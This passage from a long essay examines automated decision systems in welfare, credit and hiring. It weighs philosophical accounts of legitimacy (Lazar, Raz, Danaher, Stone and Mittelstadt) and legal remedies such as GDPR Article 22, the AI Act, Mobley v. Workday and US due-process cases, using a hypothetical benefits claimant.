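In all four cases, somebody also had a financial reason to prefer the harmful result. Australia's government introduced Robodebt as a budget saving, Michigan's agency collected the penalties, the Dutch cabinet approved stricter checks based on a business case, and the WISeR companies take a share of what Medicare doesn't spend. These incentives may explain why correction took so long, even though outsiders saw the problems early. The Post Office had a similar interest in the shortfalls that Horizon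 reported. VioGén is different because no one in the Spanish police profits when a woman gets a low score, although a low score does mean fewer patrols.

### Automation that helped

These cases are famous because they went badly. Agencies that pay people correctly and on time rarely face inquiries, so these cases can't show how often automated systems fail.

Michigan has also used automation to help people. The state lets people with old convictions clear their records, which makes it easier to find work and housing. In *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (2020), J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr found that only 6.5 per cent of those eligible had done so within five years, since they had to apply to a court, often with a lawyer's help. In 2023 the state began to clear eligible records automatically, and officials announced that this would benefit more than a million people. The program checks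 dates and types of offence, and is about as simple as the date check that refused Ruth's claim.

Software can also help people apply for aid. In *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions* (2012), Eric Bettinger, Bridget Terry Long and colleagues studied families who visited an American tax-preparation firm. For a randomly chosen group, staff used software to fill in most of the student aid form from the family's tax return. Among students finishing high school, 36 per cent of this group completed two years of college, compared with 28 per cent of the others. Families who received only information about the aid did no better than those who received nothing.

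These programs used the same kind of records as Robodebt and MiDAS, but they differ in what happens when somebody does nothing. A person in Michigan who never opens her post still has her record cleared, whereas the same person in Australia got a debt. When an automatic grant goes wrong, the cost tends to fall on the deployer or the public, as it did with the Danish tax authority's dividend refunds. Such errors can be expensive, but a government can bear a loss of €10,000 much more easily than a parent can.

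The loans to Black-owned businesses and the Swedish breast scans are part of a wider body of evidence that these systems can improve decisions as well as make access easier. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues used New York City records to simulate bail decisions by an algorithm, and estimated that it could have reduced the number of people in jail by up to 42 per cent without increasing crime. This was a simulation, and judges who override an algorithm as often as those in Virginia would achieve a smaller reduction.

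Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a randomised trial with American child-protection workers, who saw a risk score for some reports of abuse and not for others. Fewer children went to hospital with injuries when the workers had the score. The workers still decided which families to investigate, and a family with a high score did not automatically lose anything.

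## When is power exercised through automated systems legitimate?

The child-protection trial is a good argument for giving workers a risk score, but it doesn't show who had the right to introduce one or what they owed the families they scored. These questions are easier to see when a system works well, because its critics can't simply point to its mistakes.

Suppose Ruth's agency scraps the date check and buys a learned model that decides whole claims. A panel of retired tribunal judges reviews 1,000 old claims and agrees on the right decision for each. The agency's officers had got 80 of them wrong, and the model gets 30 wrong. (These figures are invented.) The model gives no reasons, and neither the agency nor the vendor can explain why it approves one claim and refuses another. The director withholds the test results and starts using the model without telling anyone outside the agency.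 Ruth claims again, and the model refuses her claim.

### What accuracy leaves open

The model's 30 errors could be 20 wrong refusals and 10 wrong payments. Lowering the score a claimant needs for approval could change that to 10 wrong refusals and 20 wrong payments. The model would be as accurate as before, but half as many people would be denied money they are entitled to, and twice as many would receive money they are not entitled to. No test can show which mixture is better, because that depends on how much a claimant's rent matters compared with public money. Somebody has to make that choice, and at Ruth's agency an engineer at the vendor made it.

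Being good at making a decision also doesn't give someone the right to make it. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, imagine a person who spends on impulse and likes risky investments. A friend who invests well might manage her money better than she does, but the friend has no right to take it over.

The comparison with someone who wastes her own money is less decisive for benefits. She has the right to decide how to spend that money, even badly, but Ruth never had the right to decide her own benefits claim. Someone else has to decide it, so it seems reasonable to care a good deal about how well they would do it.

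### Lazar's three standards

Lazar thinks power over people needs a justification even when its holder uses it well, because it conflicts with freedom, social equality and collective self-determination. Ruth is less free because the agency could wrongly stop her money, even if it never does. She is not the agency's equal, however kindly it treats her, because it can decide things for her and she can't do the same to it. A community is not governing itself when a few people set the terms on which everyone lives.

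Good results may outweigh these objections. But Lazar believes this leaves a "moral residue", so people should try to answer the objections and not just outweigh them. Answering them requires power to meet standards for what it is used for, how it is used and who uses it.

The "what" standard requires justified ends. Ruth's agency meets this standard if it is trying to pay the people who qualify. The "how" standard requires limits and fair procedures, such as public rules, equal treatment of similar cases, reasons that a person can see and dispute, and a way to remove officials who misuse their position. The "who" standard requires that the people in charge have a right to that role. For governing power, this means that citizens have authorised them democratically.

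Lazar illustrates the "who" standard with Covid-19 contact-tracing apps. Google and Apple chose a design that protected privacy but could not contribute to human contact tracing. Lazar argues that even if the companies struck the right balance, the health authorities of democratic countries should have made that decision.

Lazar derives a duty to explain from the "how" and "who" standards. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of whom it chose. The next day, a stranger orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. The stranger may be a constable, but nobody can check, so the town has failed to give her authority. Lazar concludes that reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether the people who govern them do so legitimately.

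Lazar thinks deployers owe explanations mainly to the public, and often about the system as a whole, and he doesn't ask for the mathematics of a model. Even if Ruth's agency couldn't explain her refusal, it could publish the rule it wanted the model to apply, the past claims the model learned from, and the name of whoever chose the cut-off. It could also test whether the model would treat Ruth differently if she were a man. Showing that the model decides for the right reasons would be harder, because a program that looks for correlations might refuse people for something unrelated to their health.

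Critics object that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would prefer a treatment that works for unknown reasons to a weaker one that doctors understand. Lazar answers that medicine is unusual, because researchers can test treatments in trials and doctors generally want what their patients want. Ruth's model falls between a medicine and a bail score. The judges gave it a real test, but the agency saves money whenever it refuses a claim, so Ruth has less reason to trust it than to trust her doctor.

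Another objection is that human decisions are opaque too, since people often invent their reasons afterwards. Lazar replies that an official can still show what procedure she followed, what evidence she used and whether she had the authority to decide, even if no one knows what she was thinking. This is a good reply, but it also strengthens the case for the model, because an agency can keep most of those records for a machine.

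His comparison with astrology is weaker. He argues that a person who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well is less self-determining than someone who understood the same choices, and that a community relying on opaque models is in a similar position. But the models' record is not luck. If an astrologer had beaten every financial adviser for twenty years, it would be sensible to listen to her, although her clients still couldn't tell when to stop trusting her.

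### Raz: authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave competence a larger role in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his service conception, an authority is legitimate over someone if following its directives would make her comply better with the reasons that already apply to her than judging for herself would. Rubel, Castro and Pham give the example of a wildlife tour in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*. The tourists already have reason to keep away from dangerous animals, but the guide knows better when to leave, so they do well to go when she tells them to.

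An officer at Ruth's agency has reason to pay people who qualify and refuse the others. If she follows the model, she will get 30 claims in 1,000 wrong instead of 80, so on Raz's test its outputs have authority over her. Raz also held that a legitimate directive replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons. If she overruled the model whenever she disagreed, she would bring back many of the 80 errors.

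Raz's test can give different answers for different kinds of question, though. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 claims arrived late because the claimant was ill, and the errors were as follows:

| | 950 ordinary claims | 50 late claims | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers decide | 75 wrong | 5 wrong | 80 wrong |
| Model decides | 10 wrong | 20 wrong | 30 wrong |
| Model decides ordinary claims, officers decide late ones | 10 wrong | 5 wrong | 15 wrong |

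The model then has authority over officers for ordinary claims, but not for claims like Ruth's. An agency that measured only overall accuracy would miss this difference.

The test is harder to apply to Ruth herself, because the model doesn't improve a decision of hers. If it wrongly refuses her, accepting the refusal makes her less likely to get what she is owed. Someone could reply that she also has reason to support a fair benefit system, and that she does so best by accepting the most accurate procedure available. That may be true, but the argument is longer than the one about the officer, and it requires Ruth to have some grounds for believing that the procedure is accurate.

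A system can have de facto authority without being competent, as the old date check did when it settled Ruth's first claim. Raz thought that a political authority probably has to be a de facto authority before it can be legitimate. But the fact that officers follow a system is not by itself evidence that they should.

Lazar denies that using power wisely gives people a right to it, and writes that even a benign dictator's subjects have good reason to overthrow him. Raz also limited what even a competent ruler may control, excluding matters where it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. That would cover the woman with the risky investments.

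### Danaher's threat of algocracy

The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), worries about systems that decide well. He defines algocracy as government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can interact with each other and with the system. The term doesn't imply that the system is bad or that computers have seized power. Danaher focuses on opacity, meaning that people can't understand the reasoning behind decisions, and sets aside the worry that governments collect data secretly.

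Danaher adapts David Estlund's argument about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. The argument assumes that some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and that some people are better at identifying those outcomes. If good outcomes make a procedure legitimate, then giving those people most of the power seems more legitimate. Estlund did not accept this conclusion, because he thought being right doesn't entitle someone to rule. He meant the argument as a problem for people who judge governments only by results.

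Danaher replaces the experts with algorithms. If the model identifies valid claims better than officers do, the same reasoning favours letting it decide, but claimants and officers then lose the chance to understand the decision and take part in it. He thinks legitimacy depends on both outcomes and procedures. Outcomes alone could justify cruelty to a witness if it produced accurate evidence, and a respectful process could still reliably lead to disaster. On his view, the model's accuracy therefore counts towards its legitimacy but isn't enough to establish it.

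He concludes that resisting such systems would be morally undesirable, because they have real advantages, and he doubts that anyone can find a satisfactory way to keep people involved. A human reviewer may not help much, since she may be unable to question a judgment she can't follow.

Ruth could tell an officer about the hospital, hear the officer's objection and answer it. When the model takes over, she can send more documents, but she has no way of knowing what is missing. Opacity is only part of the problem, because the date check was easy to understand and gave her no more room to argue than the model does. Most of all, she needs somebody who can listen to her and change the result, and making the software interpretable would not provide that by itself.

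### Is legitimacy being confused with something else?

Stone and Mittelstadt complain that much writing on automated decisions confuses legitimacy with other things, such as public acceptance. Social scientists often follow Max Weber in studying whether people believe an institution is legitimate, but people can be wrong. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct became known. Stone and Mittelstadt expect such mistakes to be common with automated systems, because people see software as objective and rarely question things they use every day. They still think public acceptance is worth measuring, since the fear of losing it can make organisations behave better.

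Stone and Mittelstadt also object to writers who treat fairness, accuracy, efficiency or expertise as grounds of legitimacy. In Lazar's terms, these concern how people use power or what they use it for, while Stone and Mittelstadt reserve "legitimacy" for the question of who may hold it. They criticize, for example, a 2020 article in which Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argued that agencies undermine their claim to power when they adopt systems they don't understand. Stone and Mittelstadt worry that, on this approach, an agency could become legitimate just by training its staff and fixing its errors.

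The charge of confusion is partly unfair. A follower of Raz who cites accuracy holds a different theory of what gives someone authority. Calo and Citron's argument can also be about who holds power. If a legislature gave an agency the right to decide claims because of its expertise, an agency that no longer has that expertise may have lost that right.

Stone and Mittelstadt first consider consent, which has to be informed and voluntary. Ruth didn't know about the model, and she can't claim the benefit anywhere else. The poorest people usually have the fewest alternatives, so consent is least likely to be voluntary for those who need the most protection.

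Another possible standard is public reason, John Rawls's idea that people should justify basic political arrangements by reasons that no reasonable person would reject. Reasonable people can probably agree that the agency should treat similar claims alike. But they will disagree about whether 20 wrong refusals and 10 wrong payments are better than the reverse, and public reason is too general to settle it.

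Stone and Mittelstadt find democratic authorisation more promising because it gives people equal influence even where they can't agree. A bank or agency that already holds legitimate power may keep using that power when it adopts new software. It needs new authorisation only if the software brings in a new party or changes the power itself. They are replying here to the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who argues that AI creates no new need for legitimation when governments use it in systems that were already coercive.

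The legitimacy of using Ruth's model depends in large part on who controls the cut-off. The legislature authorised the agency to decide claims, but nobody authorised the vendor's engineer to decide how many wrong refusals are acceptable. Himmelreich's view would be more plausible if the agency had chosen the cut-off itself and used the model only to sort claims above or below it.

### An account based on autonomy

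Rubel and colleagues try to base legitimacy on both what people want and what is good for them. They build on the philosopher Fabienne Peter, who thinks neither is enough alone. People can vote for something terrible, so their will doesn't justify everything. But evidence rarely shows that one policy is clearly best, so a government usually can't rely on evidence alone. Rubel and colleagues propose that the stronger the evidence that a policy is good, the less democratic support it needs.

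A good policy must also meet what Peter calls the access constraint: people must believe, for sound reasons, that it is good. This requires autonomy, because people can only form such a belief if they have enough information, can judge the policy by values they recognise as their own, and are free from manipulation. On this view, secrecy and manipulation make a government less legitimate even if its policy is excellent, because they prevent citizens from judging the policy for themselves.

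PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen and marks the places with red boxes on a map, is a test case for this account of legitimacy. The questions are whether it is a good policy, whether there is ample evidence for it, whether people believe in it because of that evidence, and whether the police use it as those people suppose. After police in Santa Cruz, California, began a trial of the program, burglaries in July 2011 were 27 per cent lower than in July 2010. But crime rises and falls for many reasons, and a RAND Corporation trial of a similar system found no significant effect on crime overall. There was also evidence that officers elsewhere stayed inside the red boxes, which slowed their response to emergencies. The program's supporters may therefore have been wrong about how police were using it.

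The account is useful because it separates how good a system is from how well the public can judge it. The model that refused Ruth seems to be an improvement, but the evidence for this is in the director's drawer. If the agency published the evidence and independent experts confirmed it, the model would become more legitimate without any change to the software. Ruth could then have good reason to accept the policy, even without learning why the model refused her.

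However, no amount of evidence can fully replace democratic support. The test of 1,000 files may prove that the model makes fewer mistakes, but the choice of which mistakes to treat as worse would still need that support.

### Two defences of opaque systems

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) questions Danaher's claim that opacity makes rule by algorithm illegitimate. It argues that opacity is not wrong in itself, and that human rulers who hide their reasons rule illegitimately because they fail in their duties to the public and violate its rights. An algorithm doesn't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so the standards for human governments apply to it with less force. The paper concludes only that critics of algorithmic rule need a different argument, not that such rule is legitimate.

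This argument is strongest against a pure algocracy, in which no person is in charge. Ruth's agency still has a director, who owes claimants fair treatment whatever tools she uses. If she chooses a model that makes it impossible to give reasons, she fails in that duty, just as she would if she hired an officer who refused to explain anything. As the paper says, opacity may be wrong only because of its effects on duties and rights, but it does have those effects here. In most of the cases that matter today, we can identify a human deployer who owes the explanation.

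The other defence concerns agency, a person's ability to act for herself. Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, argues that people constantly follow guidance they can't check, and that this lets them achieve more than they could alone. A child can avoid a burn without knowing that the stove is hot, because her parents told her not to touch it. A court that lacks the expertise to examine another court's reasoning may still accept its conclusion. Ferreira calls this a division of deliberative labour, since some people do the thinking and others act on the result.

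He distinguishes between knowing conformity, where people understand why the guidance they follow is right, and mere conformity, where they know only what to do. A bank manager who follows a model's advice on loans without being able to understand the model is merely conforming. If the model is good enough at identifying people who will repay, she can still run a successful loan business, and her customers can start their own businesses. If everybody insisted on understanding every process first, they could do only what they could work out alone.

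Ferreira admits that understanding is better. A manager who notices that good customer reviews help an applicant doesn't know how much they count, so she can't safely apply the insight to anyone else. He also mentions skin-cancer programs that learned to associate cancer with a ruler in the photograph, because rulers appeared more often beside cancerous lesions. He assumes that the process works, but with public systems, whether it works is often the main dispute.

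He also underestimates what people may lose. He says that those who conform to a bad process would have failed without it, because they had no other way to reach their goal. That is not true of an agency whose staff could already do the work, as Australia's could before Robodebt.

The defence also works better for the officer than for Ruth, because the model extends what the officer can do in her job, while Ruth has no use for an unexplained refusal. Ferreira accepts that conformity alone is not enough where understanding is part of the purpose, as in education, and notes that some people say the same of legal judgments. Refusing someone's only income is close enough to a legal judgment that the exception may well apply in Ruth's case.

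### Decisions that cannot be delegated

Engin and colleagues set a firmer limit. They define a "Non-Delegable Core" of government decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. They argue that a human must take part in making each of these decisions and answer for it, and that supervising from a distance or reviewing the results afterwards is not enough. They say a single welfare decision could qualify, but leave the exact boundary in each field to later work.

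Weizenbaum proposed a similar limit because computers lack compassion and wisdom, but the reason for this one is that a person must answer for the decision. Engin and colleagues think this limit becomes harder to keep as systems improve, because people defer more to better systems.

They argue that writing the rules does not keep people in control of decisions the rules don't cover, because the writers never considered those cases. They also reject having one AI system check another, because no person answers for either. A harder objection is that software can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect. They accept this, but answer that it improves the decision without making anyone responsible for it.

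It is less clear why the responsible person has to be present. Engin and colleagues themselves describe an older system in which a minister was personally responsible for every decision made under her authority. She could have seen very few of those decisions, but Parliament could still remove her. If that was real accountability, a minister could presumably answer for a model's decisions too. Engin and colleagues might reply that a civil servant used to make each decision, but then they need to explain what that person's presence added apart from the chance of a better decision.

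Their rule is also hard to satisfy. If an officer at Ruth's agency accepts whatever the model recommends, her presence is only nominal, which they say is not enough. If she decides every claim herself, errors rise from 30 in 1,000 to 80. The agency could limit this increase by letting the model approve claims alone and giving an officer every claim it would refuse. An approval coerces nobody, and the agency can correct most mistaken payments later, but someone may lose her home because of a wrong refusal.

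They apply the idea to patterns as well as single decisions. A system might disadvantage one group slightly in each of a million decisions, none serious enough to require a human. They want an institution to monitor such patterns continuously, with the power to correct them. This seems easier to defend than a human presence in every case, because an officer who looks at one file at a time could not see the pattern.

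### Where the verdicts differ

The accounts disagree about Ruth's model as the director first installed it, and about what would put it right:

| | Is it legitimate at first? | What would change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Raz | Yes over officers, but not for late claims | Leaving late claims to officers |
| Lazar | No | Published rules, a way to challenge refusals and democratic authorisation |
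| Danaher | Doubtful, despite good results | Decisions that people can understand and influence |
| Stone and Mittelstadt | No, if the vendor has gained new power | Democratic authorisation |
| Rubel and colleagues | Only partly | Public evidence that the model is better |
| Engin and colleagues | No, if refusals belong to the core | An official who really decides and answers for each refusal |

Suppose the director publishes the test results and the records used to train the model. That would largely satisfy Rubel and colleagues, but Stone and Mittelstadt would still ask who let the vendor choose the cut-off. If the legislature then debates and approves the cut-off, their main objection disappears. Engin and colleagues would still object because no person would be involved when the model refuses Ruth. If an officer then has to decide each refusal herself, a follower of Raz may object that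 the model would make better decisions.

There is less disagreement about whether the agency may use the model while it makes these changes. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that apartheid South Africa's government was illegitimate but still right to enforce the law against murder. Lazar also allows good ends to outweigh the objections to power, if people can't achieve something comparable by less objectionable means. All three could therefore accept the model for now, because going back to the officers would mean 50 more wrong decisions in every 1,000 claims. But none of them would accept the director's secrecy, because it doesn't make the model more accurate and she could end it in an afternoon.

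## What legal rights do people have against automated decisions?

If the director doesn't release the test results, Ruth can try to make her produce them. What Ruth can demand depends on where she lives and how the agency made its decision. European law gives people specific rights against automated decisions. American law relies mostly on older rules about discrimination and fair procedure, which apply whether or not anyone used a computer.

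### Who made the decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. An organisation can still make such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own. A benefits agency would normally need such a law.

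The word "solely" seems to let companies easily avoid the restriction. If one company calculates a score and another acts on it, neither has made a decision by software alone.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman, known as OQ, who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets, and said its customers made the actual decisions. The German court that heard her complaint saw a gap in the law. If only the lender counted as making the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

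The EU court closed the gap by ruling that the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* An organisation must therefore qualify for one of the exceptions before it starts making such decisions.

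The ruling did not make credit scoring illegal. According to the law firm Michalsons, the court sent the case back to Wiesbaden for a decision on whether German law validly authorises it. Lenders can also stay outside Article 22 if an employee decides each application, but a commentary on Mondaq stresses that the employee must actually deliberate. A high refusal rate can't prove that she didn't, because, like the Spanish police officers, she might have reached most of the same conclusions alone. But the court's test has a practical advantage, since it is much easier to find out what usually happens after a low score than what a banker was thinking.

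Courts have sometimes ruled that a decision was automated even though people took part in it. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's decisions to dismiss several drivers for alleged fraud were made by software alone, because its employees' involvement was little more than symbolic.

### The case against Workday

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so Derek Mobley had to use discrimination law when he sued Workday. According to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), he is a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, and he says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none. One of the jobs closely matched contract work he was already doing for the same company. Another employer rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

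Workday argued that the laws on employers don't apply to it because it only sells software. But those laws also cover "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin decided that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it something they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that secretly built a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, and under Workday's interpretation the laws would not cover the vendor, so apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

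A company that sells spreadsheets would not be liable if an employer used one to filter out every applicant over forty, because the spreadsheet only carries out the employer's instructions. Lin thought Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software does more than carry out instructions, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

The judge dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those based on disparate impact, which occurs when a practice excludes one group more than others without a good enough business reason, regardless of intent. Mobley is therefore not claiming a right to have a human read his application. If he wins, employers may still let software reject applicants, provided the results don't discriminate.

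The legal scholar Chang defends Lin's approach in *Algorithm as Agent* (2026). In common law an agent acts under someone else's control, yet employers can't see how Workday's tools rank people. Chang answers that a right to control is enough to meet this requirement, even if nobody uses it. An employer can switch off a feature, overrule a recommendation or cancel the contract.

In *‘The claims in the suit are false’* (ITPro, 2026), a Workday spokesperson says that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". That helps Workday deny making decisions, but an employer's control is also part of what makes a vendor its agent. Workday's stronger argument is that employers never delegated the decision, because recruiters treat its recommendations as one consideration among several. Chang would still call a vendor an agent if recruiters almost never overrule it. Such a record would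 suggest, but not prove, that employers had delegated the decision.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty nationwide to join the age claim. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, though many people will have sent more than one.

On 22 June 2026 Lin let further claims go ahead, as the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Plaintiffs who live outside California can use the state's discrimination law, because Workday allegedly runs its screening tools from its headquarters in California. Under that law, Workday's liability for its own conduct doesn't depend on whether the employer is liable. Lin also allowed a claim that the tools penalise signs of illness, such as a period of medical leave. She dismissed a claim on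 behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

At this stage the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law, not whether Workday discriminated. Workday says the allegations are false, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In July, Law360's page on *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported that Workday could not immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims.

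The federal government has become less likely to bring such cases itself. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, and that April the president told agencies to give disparate impact a low priority. Chang points out that private lawsuits can continue because the law on employers' agents comes from Congress and the courts, not from that guidance. California strengthened the case against vendors with its employment regulations of October 2025, which define an agent as anyone who performs a function that employers traditionally perform, including through an automated decision system.

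### Can people find out why?

A phone company refused an Austrian woman known as CK a €10-a-month mobile contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

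In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not told CK enough about her score. The company told her nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that it had complied. CK went to court again, where an expert said she needed the data about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. He said she should also see a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the company had told her the truth.

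The EU's top court ruled in February 2025 that the company must explain the "procedure and principles" it used, so that CK can understand which of her data went into the result and how, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must let her challenge the decision. A formula alone would not be enough, because most people couldn't follow it, but the court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

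A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. It can't simply refuse, as SCHUFA did. This is a sensible compromise, but more than five years after winning her first case, CK still had to go back to the Austrian court.

For the date check, Ruth would learn from an explanation of this kind that the agency would have paid her if the form had arrived nine days earlier. She could then bring up her hospital stay. For the learned model, she might learn that she would have qualified if she had moved house less often. That would give her something to object to, though it wouldn't show why moving house should matter.

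Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a decision is not solely automated. If a deployer relies on a high-risk AI system for a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. An official who uses a system's score to make the final decision would still have to account for that score. Many systems used for hiring, credit and public benefits count as high-risk.

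People may not be able to use Article 86 yet. The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, and the postponement seems to include the rules on which systems count as high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it arguably applied from August 2026. But a deployer could reply that no system officially counts as high-risk until December 2027.

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Job applicants have no general right to be told why they were rejected. In January 2026 some applicants sued Eightfold, another recruitment software company, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets people see and dispute the reports that credit agencies compile about them. Chang notes that Eightfold only recommends candidates, which makes it harder to call the company an employer's agent. If the applicants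 win, people could check what such a system holds about them without first proving discrimination.

### Can a person intervene?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that make high-risk systems to build them so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Neither article gives Ruth a right to have someone look at her claim again, and there is good reason to doubt that reviewers will catch most errors.

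Montgomery notes that the European Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 to postpone these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

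The AI Act also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, while the GDPR covers automated processing of any kind. The two laws therefore protect Ruth in different situations:

| How the agency refuses Ruth | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act's high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| The date check refuses her alone | Applies | Probably never apply |
| An officer nearly always follows a learned score | Probably applies, after SCHUFA | Apply from December 2027 |
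| An officer uses the learned model but really decides | Doesn't apply | Apply from December 2027 |
| An officer decides without software | Doesn't apply | Never apply |

Britain kept Article 22 after it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations can generally make important decisions by software alone without relying on one of the three old exceptions. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and challenge it, and have a human intervene on request. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. These limits would cover a model that read Ruth's medical letter, but perhaps not a program that looked only at dates.

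The British rules may work about as well as the European ones for someone who complains. They are worse for someone who never does, because the European prohibition protects people even if they have never heard of it.

In September 2026, California banned employers from leaving a decision to fire someone to AI alone. The ban has the same weakness as Article 22, since an employer can add a manager who approves whatever the software recommends. How much it protects workers will depend on whether courts treat such a manager the way the Dutch court treated Uber's staff.

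From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will also require many businesses to tell people before software replaces human judgment in an important decision, such as hiring or lending. People will generally be able to opt out, though in some cases a business can instead offer an appeal to a human with the authority to change the result. These regulations apply to companies, so they would not help Ruth against a public agency.

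Colorado initially went further. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece, says the state had guaranteed notice, an explanation and human review in certain sectors. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a company owned by Elon Musk in suing to overturn the law, and Colorado cut it back within weeks, before any court had ruled.

### Is there a hearing first?

People with a right to human review may get that review too late. Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana, lost her benefits after she missed an appointment because she was in hospital. The Contrarian recounts that she won her appeal the day after she died.

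In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires notice and a hearing before a state stops someone's welfare payments. New York had been stopping payments first and offering a full hearing afterwards. The court reasoned that a person who is entitled to welfare may have nothing to live on while she contests the decision. At the hearing, she must be able to speak, question witnesses against her and get a decision from someone impartial.

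*Goldberg* would probably not have helped Ruth, because it protects people who already receive a benefit and she was applying for one. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court also refused to require a full hearing before the government stops disability benefits. It reasoned that disability benefits don't depend on financial need, and that doctors' reports usually matter more than whether a claimant seems truthful. Since then, courts have weighed the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, how much extra procedure would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government.

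Automation could make that risk easier to estimate, because an agency can test a program on old cases. If Michigan had tested MiDAS and found that most of its accusations were wrong, the state would have found it very hard to defend taking people's money before giving them a chance to be heard. But a court can use such a test only if the agency runs it and discloses the result.

Under the US Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, federal agencies and states that take part in certain matching programmes can't cut off someone's benefits because of a match until they have verified it and given that person a chance to respond. Australia's Robodebt scheme instead left people to disprove debts based on unverified matches.

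### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm, instead of nurses' judgment, to set the hours of home care that disabled people received. Colin Lecher reported in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018) that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, and that the assessing nurse could only point to the computer as the explanation. Litigation over the algorithm revealed that the software had not accounted properly for cerebral palsy.

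A state judge blocked the algorithm in 2018 because the agency had not properly notified the public before adopting it. The ruling enforced a rule about how agencies make policy, the kind of protection Danielle Citron had called for ten years earlier. It did not give each patient a right to a hearing. An agency could comply by publishing the method, inviting comments and adopting it anyway.

In Idaho, the quality of the formula was a larger issue. The state cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities, and officials at first refused to reveal the formula because they considered it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union sued and got access to it. Jay Stanley explains in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted in Idaho ACLU Case* (2017) that the state had built the formula from a small set of records and discarded about two-thirds of them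 because of errors. A federal court ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process.

This is the more useful precedent for Ruth because a hearing about her own file might never reveal that the model was built from bad records. The lawyers in Idaho could show it because they represented thousands of people and could pay experts to examine the data.

### A secret score at sentencing

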